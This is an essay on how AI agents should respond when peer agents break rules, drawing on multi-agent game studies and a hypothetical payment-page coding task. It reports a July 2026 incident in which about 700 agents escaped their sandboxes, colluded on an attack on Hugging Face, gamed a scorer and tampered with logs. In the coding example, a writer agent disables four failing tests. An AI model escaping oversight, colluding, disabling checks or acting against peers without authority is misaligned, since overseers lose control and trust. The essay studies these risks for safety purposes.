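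An agent could still reason that its own refusal would make no difference. If an attack needs 300 agents and 700 have joined, one refusal won't stop it. But the developer chooses one rule for all the copies, and that rule may determine whether 700 agents join or none do. When copies of the same model face the same situation, asking what would happen if they all followed a rule comes much closer to predicting what will happen than it does with people.

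Agents are most likely to get away with breaking rules where people aren't watching closely. A release clause would relax the other agents' rules in those same places, where a mistake is hardest to correct. People can still change an unconditional rule if it could force a model to do something pointless, which is the usual objection to such rules. A model that thinks a limit has become useless can explain why and wait for an answer. This takes some time but leaves the decision with someone who can check the facts. The new Spec makes this easier for some limits. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects down to the user level, where the user can explicitly override it.

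### When following a rule helps the rule-breaker

The case for an exception is stronger for rules on working together. An agent might have to share its passwords with its teammates, carry out any subtask that the coordinating agent sends, or keep other agents' messages private. These rules make sense if the teammates can be trusted. If one of them is stealing data, an agent that keeps following the rules helps with the theft.

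Drafters can write an exception that ends an agent's duty to help when another agent breaks the rules, but leaves every safety rule in place. This works like a suspension clause between labs. It fails more safely than a release clause because an attacker who fakes a breach can make the agents stop cooperating, but can't make any of them do something dangerous. Stopping can still cause harm. If the agents schedule operations for a hospital, a false report could leave patients waiting, so an agent should stop only the part of its work that the suspected agent could misuse.

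A safety rule that forbids agents from interfering with each other's work is a harder case. It prevents a lot of trouble, but it also requires a complying agent to stand by while another deletes the company's backups. This resembles the pacifist's problem, and a narrow right of defence is again tempting.

The danger is that the agent will be wrong. In the example of the 288 reports, agents that shut down every accused peer would stop 198 innocent ones to catch 90 guilty ones. Two agents could also accuse each other, and each could shut the other down in good faith. If agents only report what they have seen, a person has to read all 288 reports, which is tedious but does much less damage.

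OpenAI and Anthropic both draw this line between refusing to take part and acting against the rule-breaker. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Under this approach, the harm may be done before anyone reads the model's report. Operators can reduce that risk by giving an agent a specific, reversible power in advance, such as pausing a shared job for an hour. An agent that uses this power is following its instructions, and a person can undo a mistaken pause.

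### A shared coding task

Suppose a company asks three AI agents to add a payment page to its website. One writes the code, one tests it, and the third may put it on the live site only after it has passed every test. The writer falls behind schedule and switches off four tests that the code keeps failing. The code now appears to pass, but the tester notices that the four tests are off.

| What the tester does | Does it take part in the breach? | Does it act against the writer? |
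|---|---|---|
| Skips some of its own checks too | Yes | No |
| Approves the code without comment | Yes | No |
| Refuses to approve the code and tells the manager | No | No |
| Pauses the release, using a power the manager gave it | No | Only as far as the manager allowed |
| Switches the tests back on without asking | No | Yes |
| Locks the writer out, or writes to the company's bank | No | Yes |

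A release clause would allow the first response. That could let through a fault the tester would otherwise have caught, on top of whatever the four missing tests would have found. The second response shows how a rule can help a rule-breaker. If the tester's instructions are just to approve any code that passes the active tests, it can follow them exactly and still help put faulty code on the live site.

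Both companies' documents support refusing and telling the manager. The tester can also keep checking parts of the website that don't depend on the payment code. If the manager is asleep and the third agent might release the page anyway, a power to pause the release would protect customers until morning.

Switching the tests back on would often be harmless, but the manager may have told the writer to switch them off because the tests themselves were faulty. In that case, switching them on would undo approved work, and the agents might keep reversing each other's changes, whereas a message to the manager takes a minute of someone's time. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that under the new Spec, a model may not exceed its agreed limits even when doing so would serve the user's interests.

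If the writer is a copy of the tester, nothing in the table changes, but the manager should trust the tests less. A copy that shares the writer's habits may accept the same excuses for a shortcut, so a different model would make a better tester.

The manager could also be at fault. Suppose the manager ordered the writer to switch off the tests to meet a deadline. If the tests check only the page's layout, the manager is entitled to waive them and the tester should carry on. If they check that strangers can't read customers' card numbers, the tester should refuse and say why, but it still shouldn't write to the bank. The manager could then use another tool and release the page anyway, which is a real drawback of limiting a model to refusal.

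### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

Few people have seen what large numbers of agents do when some of them break the rules. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

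About 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them apart. They found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them, or 58 percent, joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that within four hours the agents developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with the logs. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

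The incident shows that hundreds of agents can join in each other's breaches even when others refuse. About 500 agents did not join, and at least one declined because it judged another agent's conduct malicious, but the attack still went ahead. A rule that only forbids agents from joining in will not stop those that don't follow it, so people also need to receive reports and be able to shut agents down.

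It is much harder to tell whether the agents joined because others had. Because they had similar goals, many might have attempted something like the plan alone, and the investigators had no comparison group of agents without a message board. Some of the 500 may never have seen the plan, in which case they didn't refuse anything. The investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but the investigators wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

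One of them, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. Under a directly relevant root rule in OpenAI's new Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Otherwise, an agent that thinks it is in a simulation could conclude that neither its own breaches nor those of its peers matter.

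### Experiments with free-riders

Researchers can control what the other players do in simple games, which nobody could do in the July incident. In a public goods game, each player chooses whether to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Suppose four players have 100 points each, and the pool doubles before all four share it equally. If everyone contributes their points, each ends up with 200. If one player keeps its points, it ends up with 250 and the others with 150. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 100.

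Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado used a game of this kind in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while o1, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering, contributed 20 percent. They also compared several models in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and paid less often to punish free-riders. When the two kinds of model played together repeatedly, groups with more reasoning models earned less overall.

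*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, had language models join one of two groups in each round and then decide how much to contribute. Only one group let its members spend points to reward or punish each other. In an earlier experiment with people, most players eventually moved to the group with sanctions and contributed heavily. Some of the models also reached high and stable cooperation, but others went back and forth, gradually stopped contributing, or stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. OpenAI's o1 models did particularly badly, even though sanctions were available to them.

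The ability to punish seems to help only some models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had models decide how much to give to partners whose earlier behaviour they could see. When the models could also spend some of their resources to punish others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not.

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tests whether models can share a resource without exhausting it. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, so when the lake is full they can safely take 50 tons in total, or 10 each. The researchers tested 15 models for up to 12 simulated months. Most models failed, and even the best avoided exhausting the resource in fewer than 54 percent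 of runs.

The agents got considerably better results when asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. This question is close to Kant's test, and it works well here because all the agents receive the same prompt. The researchers also added a greedy newcomer to a group that had learned to cooperate. Sometimes the newcomer reduced its catch after the others objected, and sometimes the fishery collapsed.

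The fishery can collapse quickly. If four agents take 10 tons each and the newcomer takes 30, they leave 30 tons, which grow to 60. If all five try to take the same amounts the next month, they empty the lake, because they want 70 tons and only 60 are left. The four could save the fishery by taking less, but they would be leaving fish for the newcomer.

A 2025 replication of GovSim put different models in the same group and found that the stronger ones could lead the weaker ones to behave more sustainably. Agents can therefore influence each other to comply with rules as well as to break them. This is encouraging for mixed groups, but all the agents in GovSim's simulated lake can see when the fish stock is shrinking, and the result may not hold where damage is harder to see.

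*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), by Steffen Backmann and colleagues, bears more directly on safety rules. It tested models in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game where the selfish choice was also morally wrong. How often models chose the moral option varied with the game, the story and the opponent's behaviour, and no model chose it every time. This suggests that models may treat some moral duties as conditional on what others do, even if nobody has written a release clause for those duties.

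### What games can show about deployed agents

Keeping one's points in a public goods game is often a legitimate way to play and doesn't breach a safety rule, and contributing less in response to a free-rider can be sensible. A model that does this may still refuse to disable a security check, even after another agent has disabled one. Players also know their exact payoffs, while an agent writing code has no score that rises when it breaks a rule, unless its training or instructions have created one. The July agents had something like a score because they were working on a test with an automated scorer, so the games may be more informative about such tests than about ordinary office work.

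The percentages are also a poor guide to the agents that companies use at the end of 2026, because GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024 and developers have since changed how they train models and what they ask them to do. The games still show that more reasoning does not by itself make a model more cooperative, and that a sanction that works on one model may have no effect on another.

A more direct experiment would use tasks like the payment page. Researchers could give the tester the same code in every run and vary only the writer's conduct. In some runs the writer would follow the rules, in others it would break them, and in others the tester would receive a false report of a breach. Researchers would separately record whether the tester broke a safety rule, stopped helping, told a person or interfered with the writer. A model without a hidden release clause should break its own rules equally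 often in all three versions.

If failures are rare, this test would need many runs, but it would still be practical. Suppose the tester breaks a rule in 5 percent of runs when the writer complies and in 10 percent when the writer doesn't. Researchers would need about 435 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They should also run many copies together, because an agent that resists one rule-breaking peer may not resist 700 of them.
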